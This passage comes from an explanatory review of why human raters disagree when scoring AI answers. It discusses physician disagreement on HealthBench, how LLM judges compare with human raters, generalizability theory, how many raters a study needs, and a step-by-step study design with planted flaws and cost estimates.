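A physician then reviewed 20 of the most ambiguous cases and agreed with the panel's middle verdict in only six. GPT-5.4 had seen the panel's ratings and described what the panel disagreed about. The physician rated these descriptions at least 4 out of 5 in every case, but agreed with the model's own verdict in only ten. Linzmayer and colleagues conclude that people recognised the same clinical question but resolved it differently.

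This is some evidence that real ambiguity divides experts, although it comes from one reviewer and 20 cases chosen because they were highly contested. Some of the disagreement may also have come from missing details. A patient's post might omit their temperature or how long the pain has lasted, and Linzmayer and colleagues do not separate out the cases that such a detail would have settled.

### Borderline replies

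The third explanation predicts the most disagreement about middling answers. Borgohain and Mariathas found this inverted U when they compared disagreement with the quality of replies. They estimated quality from the share of verdicts that marked a criterion as met. Physicians split on 38.5% of cases in the lowest quality band, where that share was below half, and on 1.9% of cases where it was above 94%.

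Part of this pattern is automatic, because the same verdicts determine both quality and disagreement. When two physicians judge a case, the share of positive verdicts is 0%, 50% or 100%, and it is 50% only if they disagree. Disagreement would therefore be highest in the middle of the scale whatever the physicians thought of the replies.

Borgohain and Mariathas therefore re-estimated quality for each case without using the verdicts on that case. The share of variation that quality explained fell from 8.3% to 3.0%. The remaining effect is too large to be due to chance, but some overlap may persist because the new estimate still draws on the same pool of replies to each conversation.

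The published rates clearly show that physicians agreed about very good replies, but they don't show the same for terrible ones. The lowest band combines terrible replies with nearly middling ones, so its 38.5% rate doesn't isolate agreement about the terrible ones. The conclusion that physicians agreed about those depends on the curve Borgohain and Mariathas fitted to the data.

### What did not predict disagreement

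No other feature helped much in predicting which cases would divide physicians. Given one split case and one unanimous case, a model that used the length of the reply, the wording of the criterion and similar features would pick out the split case 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Predictions based on the meaning of the text did no better than chance. Some medical specialties had slightly more disagreement than others, but none of the 300 pairwise comparisons was statistically significant.

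Value-laden wording in the criteria was associated with more disagreement but explained only about 1% of the variation. That figure may understate the effect of vague criteria, because the measure of wording was unreliable. Three language models classified the criteria as factual, procedural or value-laden, and the share classified as value-laden ranged from 71% to 91% depending on the model.

Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, encountered the same problem with HealthBench Professional, a later test based on clinicians' conversations. They asked five language models to look for flaws in its physician-written criteria. A majority flagged 16.4% of the criteria as subjective and 11.3% as combining several requirements. These percentages are rough because the models agreed poorly on which criteria had each flaw, with average kappas of 0.08 to 0.30.

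A combined criterion can leave out information the rater needs, even when the patient has supplied every relevant fact. If a reply must list "all of the following" warning signs and lists three of four, a physician who reads the criterion strictly would fail it, while one who cares about the overall advice might pass it. More detail about the patient would not settle that disagreement.

### What two verdicts per case leave open

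In 94.1% of cases, exactly two physicians gave a verdict. If they split, we cannot tell whether one of them holds an unusual view or the profession is evenly divided. Two physicians will split 18% of the time on a reply that 90% of their colleagues would pass, and they will agree half the time on a reply that divides the profession evenly.

No physician marked the same case twice, so the study can't separate differences in physicians' standards from each physician's own inconsistency. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that inconsistency could account for 20% to 40% of their remainder, based on a study in which pathologists reread biopsies, but they have no HealthBench data to test this.

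The small number of verdicts also makes it hard to say how well an LLM judge could do. Agnoli and colleagues compared GPT-4.1's verdicts with physicians' on 3,000 HealthBench cases using macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on "met" and "not met" verdicts. A perfect score is 1. GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 against the physicians, and the physicians scored 0.681 against one another.

Borgohain and Mariathas attribute GPT-4.1's similar score in OpenAI's own test to a ceiling set by physicians' disagreement. A rough calculation from their published rates puts the ceiling higher, at about 0.86, which is what a judge would score if it matched every unanimous pair and one of the two physicians in every split. No real judge could count on reaching that, because some pairs agreed by luck. GPT-4.1 therefore matches physicians about as well as another physician would, but a better judge may still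 be possible.

### How far the findings apply to everyday conversation

Results from one kind of medical case may not apply to another, let alone to everyday conversation. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), physicians agreed with each other 77% of the time on one set of clinical cases and 88% on a set from an emergency room. HealthBench's conversations are mostly synthetic. Borgohain and Mariathas do not compare single questions with longer exchanges, which might reduce disagreement by supplying missing details or increase it by adding conditions that raters weigh differently.

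An experiment with more ordinary questions somewhat supports the idea that missing information matters. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) collected 3,580 questions from tests of language models. Three language models all classified 1,881 of them as needing more context, such as "Is coffee good for you?", where the answer may depend on whether the person has high blood pressure.

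Malaviya and colleagues added the missing context as follow-up questions with answers, then asked people to choose between two models' responses. They tested three pairs of models on 100 questions each, with three raters per comparison. Some raters saw only the original question, while others also saw the context and judged responses written either with or without it. The table gives the average share of raters who agreed with the majority.

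| Models compared | No context | Only raters saw the context | Models and raters saw the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 70.7% | 75.0% | 76.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 66.0% | 71.3% | 74.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | 71.3% | 74.0% | 74.3% |

Agreement rose in all six comparisons, by 2.7 to 8.7 points, but only the largest rise was statistically significant. Comparing raters' votes with their own majority inflates their scores, as it did with the recalculated MT-Bench accuracy. Three people choosing at random between the first response, the second and a tie would score about 63%.

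Malaviya and colleagues randomly chose which raters saw the context, so their experiment is better evidence of cause than the HealthBench comparison. But raters who saw the context also had to check each response against every follow-up answer before choosing, so some of the improvement may have come from using a checklist. Checklists also helped raters agree in studies of the first explanation.

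Context did not always help raters choose. When both models and raters had context, the majority called a tie in 14% to 20% of comparisons, compared with 4% to 11% without it. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that people had no clear preference when both responses suited the user, much like the raters in the pilot study by Subasic and colleagues.

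## How one study can separate subjective criteria from model weakness

Malaviya and colleagues could tell how missing context affected agreement because they changed little besides the context. Separating all four explanations takes several such comparisons, but one study can make most of them with the same set of answers.

Suppose a team's model averages 4.3 out of 5 on factual questions and 3.6 on long conversations, and raters agree less on the conversations. The team wants to know whether the model is worse at conversation or the criteria are subjective.

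### Step 1: Score experts' answers alongside the model's

The team has human experts do the same tasks as the model, mixes the two sets of answers, and gives them to raters who don't know which is which. Suppose the averages are as follows.

| | Facts | Conversations | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 4.3 | 3.6 | 0.7 |
| Experts | 4.6 | 4.1 | 0.5 |
| Experts' lead | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Strict raters or a demanding scale would lower the experts' scores too. The experts' scores drop by 0.5 points and the model's by 0.7, so an estimated 0.2 points of the model's drop come from its own weakness. This comparison can't explain the other 0.5.

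The calculation assumes that experts are equally good at both tasks. If 0.3 of the experts' own drop comes from worse answers, raters and scoring explain only 0.2 of the model's drop, and worse answers explain 0.5. The team can test the assumption by checking how often experts break a condition the user set. If they break 1% of conditions in short answers and 10% in conversations, they are worse at conversations. The team could also have a second expert revise each answer and new raters score both versions. If revision helps the conversations much more than the factual answers, the original conversations probably had more faults. Neither test is conclusive for a criterion like warmth, because people may not agree on what a perfect answer is.

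*TasteVal* (2026) tests how well AI systems design experiments. To get strong expert attempts, the researchers recruited 24 people with relevant research experience and paid each to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field before starting. At least two experts attempted each task, and the researchers used the best attempt as the baseline.

However, using the best attempt would distort the subtraction in the table. The better of two independent, normally distributed scores is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean. If experts' scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 on facts and 0.6 on conversations, picking the better attempt raises the first average by 0.17 and the second by 0.34. The experts' drop would shrink from 0.5 to 0.33. The team should use average expert scores for the subtraction and keep the best attempts as examples of what is possible.

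Raters also need to score responses without knowing whether a human or a model wrote them. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people chose between literary passages written by AI and by humans. They picked the AI passage 47.8% of the time when the labels were correct, and 61.5% when the AI passage was labeled as human-written. Removing the labels may not be enough if raters can recognize the model by its headings or long replies. The team can ask raters to guess the author after scoring, then check whether the scores correlate with the guesses.

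Conversations are harder to compare than single answers because each reply changes what the user says next. In *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations*, Nagda, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 10 physicians and Google's medical system AMIE hold consultations on the same 100 scenarios. Fifteen trained actors played the patients, and 20 other physicians evaluated the consultations. AMIE had no face on screen, so the physicians kept their cameras off. A cheaper method is to stop a conversation at a chosen turn and have the expert and the model each write the next reply, but this misses faults that build up over several turns.

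The scoring can also exaggerate the 0.2. Experts can't score above 5, which may hide some of their lead on facts. A rule that passes a conversation only if every reply passes has a larger effect. If experts get 98% of replies right and the model gets 95%, they are 3 points apart on single replies but 13 points apart on five-reply conversations (90% against 77%). The team should therefore report success per reply as well.

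A gap of 0.2 also takes a lot of data to establish, because each of the four averages has sampling error. If scores have a standard deviation of 1 and each average comes from 100 separate answers, the gap has a standard error of 0.2, so chance could easily explain a gap of that size. With 400 answers per average, the standard error is 0.1. Giving the experts and the model the same questions reduces the standard error further.

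### Step 2: Use several raters and repeat some scores

To find out why raters disagree, the team needs several raters to score each answer, and needs raters to score some answers again on a second occasion. It can then estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from answer quality, rater leniency, disagreement between raters about particular answers, and raters' inconsistency with their own earlier scores. In educational testing, this method is called generalizability theory.

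Kishore works through an example in which three human raters score 120 written requests from 0 to 5. The scores are simulated, so they illustrate the method and say nothing about real raters. The variance is 0.871 between answers, 0.145 between raters (leniency) and 0.391 for disagreement and inconsistency combined. The reliability of the average of k raters is

reliability = 0.871 / (0.871 + 0.391 / k)

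This gives a reliability of 0.69 for one rater and 0.87 for three. The formula leaves out leniency because it doesn't affect how the answers rank. Leniency does matter when a score has to reach a fixed pass mark, or when different raters score the facts and the conversations. In those cases, adding 0.145 / k to the denominator lowers reliability to 0.62 for one rater and 0.83 for three.

Repeat scores make it possible to split the variance of 0.391 into inconsistency and rater-by-answer disagreement. The variance from inconsistency is half the average squared difference between a rater's two scores for the same answer. If that average is 0.30, inconsistency accounts for 0.15 and rater-by-answer disagreement for the other 0.24. High inconsistency suggests that raters make errors or that several scores are acceptable. High rater-by-answer disagreement suggests that raters apply different standards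 or that some consistently misread the instructions.

Only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the ACL Anthology, an archive of language technology research, reported repeat scores, according to a count cited in *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), an interview study. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* warns that repeats take time and money, and that raters may become careless or relax their standards as they tire. Raters may also remember their first score, which would make them look more consistent than they are. The team should therefore wait some weeks before repeating, hide the repeats among new answers, and check whether the second scores are generally higher or lower than the first.

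Variances describe the raters as a group. The team can use a Rasch model, which estimates each rater's severity and each item's difficulty, to find which raters interpret which criteria unusually. *Rating the Raters* (2026) adds a term for how much stricter a rater is on one item than their general severity would predict. In its hate-speech data, LLM judges seemed to read the most severe items more literally than people did, but to apply the overall label "hate speech" more broadly.

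#### How many raters

*PainterBench* (2026), a test in which language models make drawings, uses the correlation r between two raters' scores to calculate how many raters it needs. A reliability of 0.75 requires 3(1 − r) / r raters, rounded up. That means two raters when r is 0.69, as in Kishore's example, and five when r is 0.39, the correlation for creativity in an earlier collection of drawings. A reliability of 0.90 requires 9(1 − r) / r raters, also rounded up.

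The researchers estimated r from a pilot of 30 drawings and planned for the low end of its likely range, in case the pilot made raters look more consistent than they are. This gave 12 raters for creativity, compared with about seven under their best estimate.

More raters can't make up for too few tasks. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, Song, Lee and Jiao (2025) analysed 120 pieces of Chinese writing by 30 students, each scored by the same two trained raters. Adding a second rater improved reliability most, and they projected that a third would add little. On email tasks, one rater's score had a reliability of 0.85 as a measure of the particular email, but only 0.54 as a guide to how well the student would do on other emails. Similarly, three raters may agree closely about one conversation without their scores showing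 how the model handles conversations in general.

Researchers disagree about how to divide a fixed number of ratings. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating each document once gave more stable results than rating half as many documents twice, because a second rating reduces the rater's error but not the variation between documents. If we use Kishore's variances and ignore leniency, one rating for each of 300 answers gives an average with a standard error of 0.065, compared with 0.10 for three ratings for each of 100 answers.

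*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reaches the opposite conclusion. It finds that collecting as many as 100 ratings per item, rather than fewer, can make a significance test between two models more repeatable. The best number may be even higher when the analysis tracks individual raters across items. On DICES, a collection of conversations rated for safety, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that tracking raters raised the best number from 40 to 100 for one measure of error.

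A team that wants to explain disagreement needs more than one rating per answer, but if it collected 100 ratings per conversation, it could cover very few conversations. A reasonable compromise would be two or three raters for every answer and ten or more for a random subset.

#### What more raters cannot settle

Adding raters averages out error, but it can't resolve a real difference in standards. Suppose 60% of users like short replies and would give a terse answer a 4, while 40% want an explanation and would give it a 2. The average from five raters could fall anywhere between 2 and 4. With 500 raters, it would be very close to 3.2, a score that none of them would give. That average would be precise for these users, but users with other tastes would have a different one.

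In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), blinded physicians rated AMIE's conversations higher than the patients did on all four questions both groups answered, including one on empathy. Adding more physicians would not bring the average closer to the patients' view. The team should report such groups' scores separately and decide whose standards matter before collecting scores.

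### Step 3: Pair each judgement criterion with a checkable one

Raters who judge whether a conversation is helpful can also answer a factual question about it, such as whether any dish in the dinner conversation contains nuts. If two raters disagree about the nuts, one of them is wrong, because the almond cake contains them. Raters who agree about the nuts but score the conversation's helpfulness 1 and 4 probably have different standards.

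The checkable question also tests the model, as in the split-instruction experiment. Suppose the team's 3.6 is the average score for 200 conversations. The model met every condition in 120 of them, which average 4.1, and broke at least one in the other 80, which average 2.85. The low overall score then comes mostly from conversations with a definite fault, which points to a weak model. If both groups averaged 3.6, raters would be marking the model down for something the conditions don't cover.

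Part of that difference could be a halo effect, in which a rater who notices the almond cake also marks down the conversation's coherence. Using different raters for the two criteria would prevent this. Hard conversations may also cause broken conditions and clumsy replies, so the team should compare conversations of similar difficulty.

Nagda and colleagues used both kinds of criterion to evaluate their consultations. Each scenario came with a correct diagnosis, plausible alternatives and a 20-point rubric, and the patient actors also rated their experience. Physician evaluators rated AMIE as good as or better than the human physicians at diagnosis and management, but the actors preferred the human physicians for building rapport, a difference that a single overall score would have hidden.

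Software can check some conversations. In *SAGE* (Khoury, Lin and Mishra, 2026), a program compares a booking's record before and after each reply. In one example, a user asks for Oxford and the system confirms Cambridge without recording the number of people. The reply reads smoothly, so a person who sees only the conversation might accept it. This method needs a task with required details and a definite end, which casual chat doesn't have.

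### Step 4: Plant a known flaw

The team plants flaws to test whether raters notice them. It adds one fault to a sound conversation and gives the original and the flawed version to different raters, who score the conversation and list any faults they find. In the dinner conversation, the team could replace a fruit salad with the almond cake.

If only half the raters mention the nuts, and those who do all give a 1, the main problem is rater error. If every rater mentions the nuts but the scores range from 1 to 4, the raters have different standards. Scores for the unaltered version show how much raters disagree without the flaw and how often they report faults that aren't there.

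If two conversations differed only in the flaw, anyone comparing them could find it by looking for the change. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a test for LLM judges, avoids this by using conversations that are similar but not identical. A language model writes both from the same source document. In the worse one, the assistant makes one of seven kinds of mistake in a single turn, such as contradicting itself, inventing an answer or forgetting an early instruction. In the better one, the assistant faces the same kind of difficulty and handles it well.

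The judge has to name the better conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw, and gets credit only if all three are right. With five turns, random guessing would succeed one time in 70, compared with one time in two if the judge only had to name the better conversation. Human raters could answer the same three questions.

Of 1,200 such pairs, 821 passed automated checks that the flaw was in the planned turn and nothing else was wrong. Tang and colleagues then read 120 of the remaining pairs and found 17 ambiguous or wrongly labelled. The judges' rankings also depended on which model wrote the pairs. GPT-5.5 ranked second among 21 judges when it wrote and checked the pairs itself, but when Claude Opus 4.7 wrote them, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus rose from eleventh to third. It is therefore better to use different models to plant the flaws and to judge them.

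A planted flaw may also be real without mattering to people. Khoury and colleagues altered single turns in existing dialogues and had two annotators judge 200 altered and unaltered turns. The annotators agreed on 97% of them (kappa 0.94). They recognised all 14 bookings that the system confirmed too early and 95% of the details it had made up. But when the system failed to record something the user had said, they called only 1 of 30 turns a failure.

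The annotators could see the booking record, so they either overlooked the missing detail or thought it harmless. The team can find out which by pointing out the flaw afterwards and asking raters whether it would change their score. Khoury and colleagues' result also shows that high agreement doesn't mean raters will penalize a fault, since two people with a kappa of 0.94 nearly always passed the same one.

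Editing can leave traces that raters notice instead of the flaw. In *TurnNat* (2026), people listened to natural spoken dialogues and versions with altered timing, and preferred the natural one in 70% of judgements. They also rated clips edited to make a speaker come in too early as 0.67 points more artificial-sounding on a five-point scale. Some may have disliked the sound of the edit rather than the interruption. The team can test for this by including edits that change a conversation without harming it.

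The team should use more than one type of flaw, because some are easier to find than others. In *Evaluation-as-Search* (2026), researchers added one error to each of a set of answers about meetings, and an automated evaluator checked them. It caught 93 of 95 errors that attributed a statement to the wrong speaker, but only 44 of 56 changed numbers. The team should also vary where in the conversation the flaw appears, since raters may give later replies more weight.

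### Step 5: Separate agreed items from contested ones

The team can now separate the conversations raters agree on from those they dispute. If raters agree that an answer deserves a 2, that is good evidence that the answer is weak. An average of 2 from scores of 1, 1 and 4 is weaker evidence.

A study should use different scores to sort the conversations and to measure the results. Some conversations will look contested only because one rater made a mistake, and if the same scores are used for both, that mistake will also affect the average. With six raters, three can provide the scores for sorting and the other three can provide the scores for the results.

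This precaution matters even more when the team wants an LLM judge to replace people, because the usual way of checking a judge can make it look better than people. The savings are tempting, since experts who compared professional work for *GDPval* (2025) needed more than an hour per comparison on average, while one judge in Tang and colleagues' test cost about a fifth of a cent per pair.

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses three collections of human ratings of code and text about code. Researchers often measure how well a judge agrees with a panel's median score, then compare that with how well individual raters agree with one another. This favours the judge, because a median is steadier than one person's score and so easier to match. The paper instead compares each rater with the median of the other raters. The figures below are alphas for ratings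 of how well messages explain the reason for a code change, using only the messages that raters disputed.

| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 with the median of six raters | 0.63 |
| Raters with one another | 0.40 |
| Each rater with the median of the other five | 0.57 |

GPT-4's 0.63 is only 0.06 above the matched baseline of 0.57, and the difference is not statistically significant. It fell to 0.03 when separate groups of raters chose the disputed messages and supplied the scores. Comparing GPT-4's 0.63 with the 0.40 for people makes its lead seem much larger.

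Even a matched baseline can mislead if researchers select items by disagreement. On disputed code summaries, GPT-4-turbo beat the matched baseline by 0.43 when rating how well the summary covered the content. He et al. then put a human rater in the judge's place and used the other raters' scores to determine which summaries counted as disputed. The human led by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python. A rater whose scores play no part in the selection can look better than the raters whose disagreement determined it, so GPT-4-turbo's lead is not evidence that it judges disputed summaries better than people do.

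Across all items, the best judge from each original study scored below the matched baseline on every criterion, though not every gap was statistically significant. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not consistently do better. These results are about software, and judges may compare differently with people when rating dialogue.

A panel of LLM judges is also a poor way to find out whether a criterion is subjective. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (Boustanifar and Mansouri, 2026), seven language models scored transcripts of company earnings calls on 13 measures. On average, 34% of the variation came from differences between the transcripts, 33% from some models being more lenient than others, and 32% from disagreements over particular transcripts. The models agreed most on sentiment, with an average correlation of 0.85. They agreed least, at 0.23, when asked to count specific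 words, such as names and dates, and divide by the transcript's length. Counting names is hardly more subjective than judging sentiment, so the low agreement probably came from models that count badly.

### Reading the results

The table shows which explanation each pattern favours.

| Pattern | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|
| Experts' scores drop as much as the model's | Standards, strict raters or scoring rules |
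| The model's scores drop further than experts', and it breaks more checkable conditions | Weaker model |
| Raters miss planted flaws or often change their own scores | Rater error |
| Raters repeat their scores but change them once the instructions are clearer | Vague instructions |
| Raters repeat their scores and notice the same flaws but deduct different amounts | Different standards |
| Raters disagree about middling answers but agree about good ones | Weaker model, which also lowers agreement |
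| Success per reply holds steady while the share of conversations that pass falls | Scoring rule |
| Raters find planted flaws as often as before, but kappa falls as more answers pass | Agreement statistic |

Several rows may apply at once. A model might break more conditions in conversations while raters also disagree about how much each broken condition matters. The first step estimates the model's share, and the repeats and planted flaws help divide the rest.

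The steps take very different amounts of time. Suppose a pilot uses 60 factual questions and 60 conversations, with one expert answer to each. Rating takes 2 minutes for a factual answer and 15 for a conversation. An expert needs 10 minutes to answer a question and 30 to hold a conversation. Checking a conversation against its conditions takes 5 minutes.

| Work | Hours | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
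| Three raters score the model's answers | 51 | Can't separate the explanations |
| Experts answer, and three raters score them | 91 | Experts may be worse at conversation |
| Raters repeat a fifth of their scores | 20 | They may remember the first score |
| One person checks all conversations against conditions | 10 | Conditions may miss what users value |
| Three raters score 30 conversations with planted flaws | 23 | Planted flaws may not resemble real ones |
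| Three more raters score every conversation | 90 | Few conversations may be disputed |

The total is about 285 hours, and a study this small could detect only a model-specific gap of about half a point or more. Detecting a gap of 0.2 would take roughly 400 tasks of each kind. Comparing professional work would take even longer, since experts needed an hour or more per comparison for *GDPval*.

A team with less money could start with the repeat scores and checkable conditions, which add only about 30 hours. If raters can't reproduce their own scores, the team should improve the instructions before paying experts to write answers.
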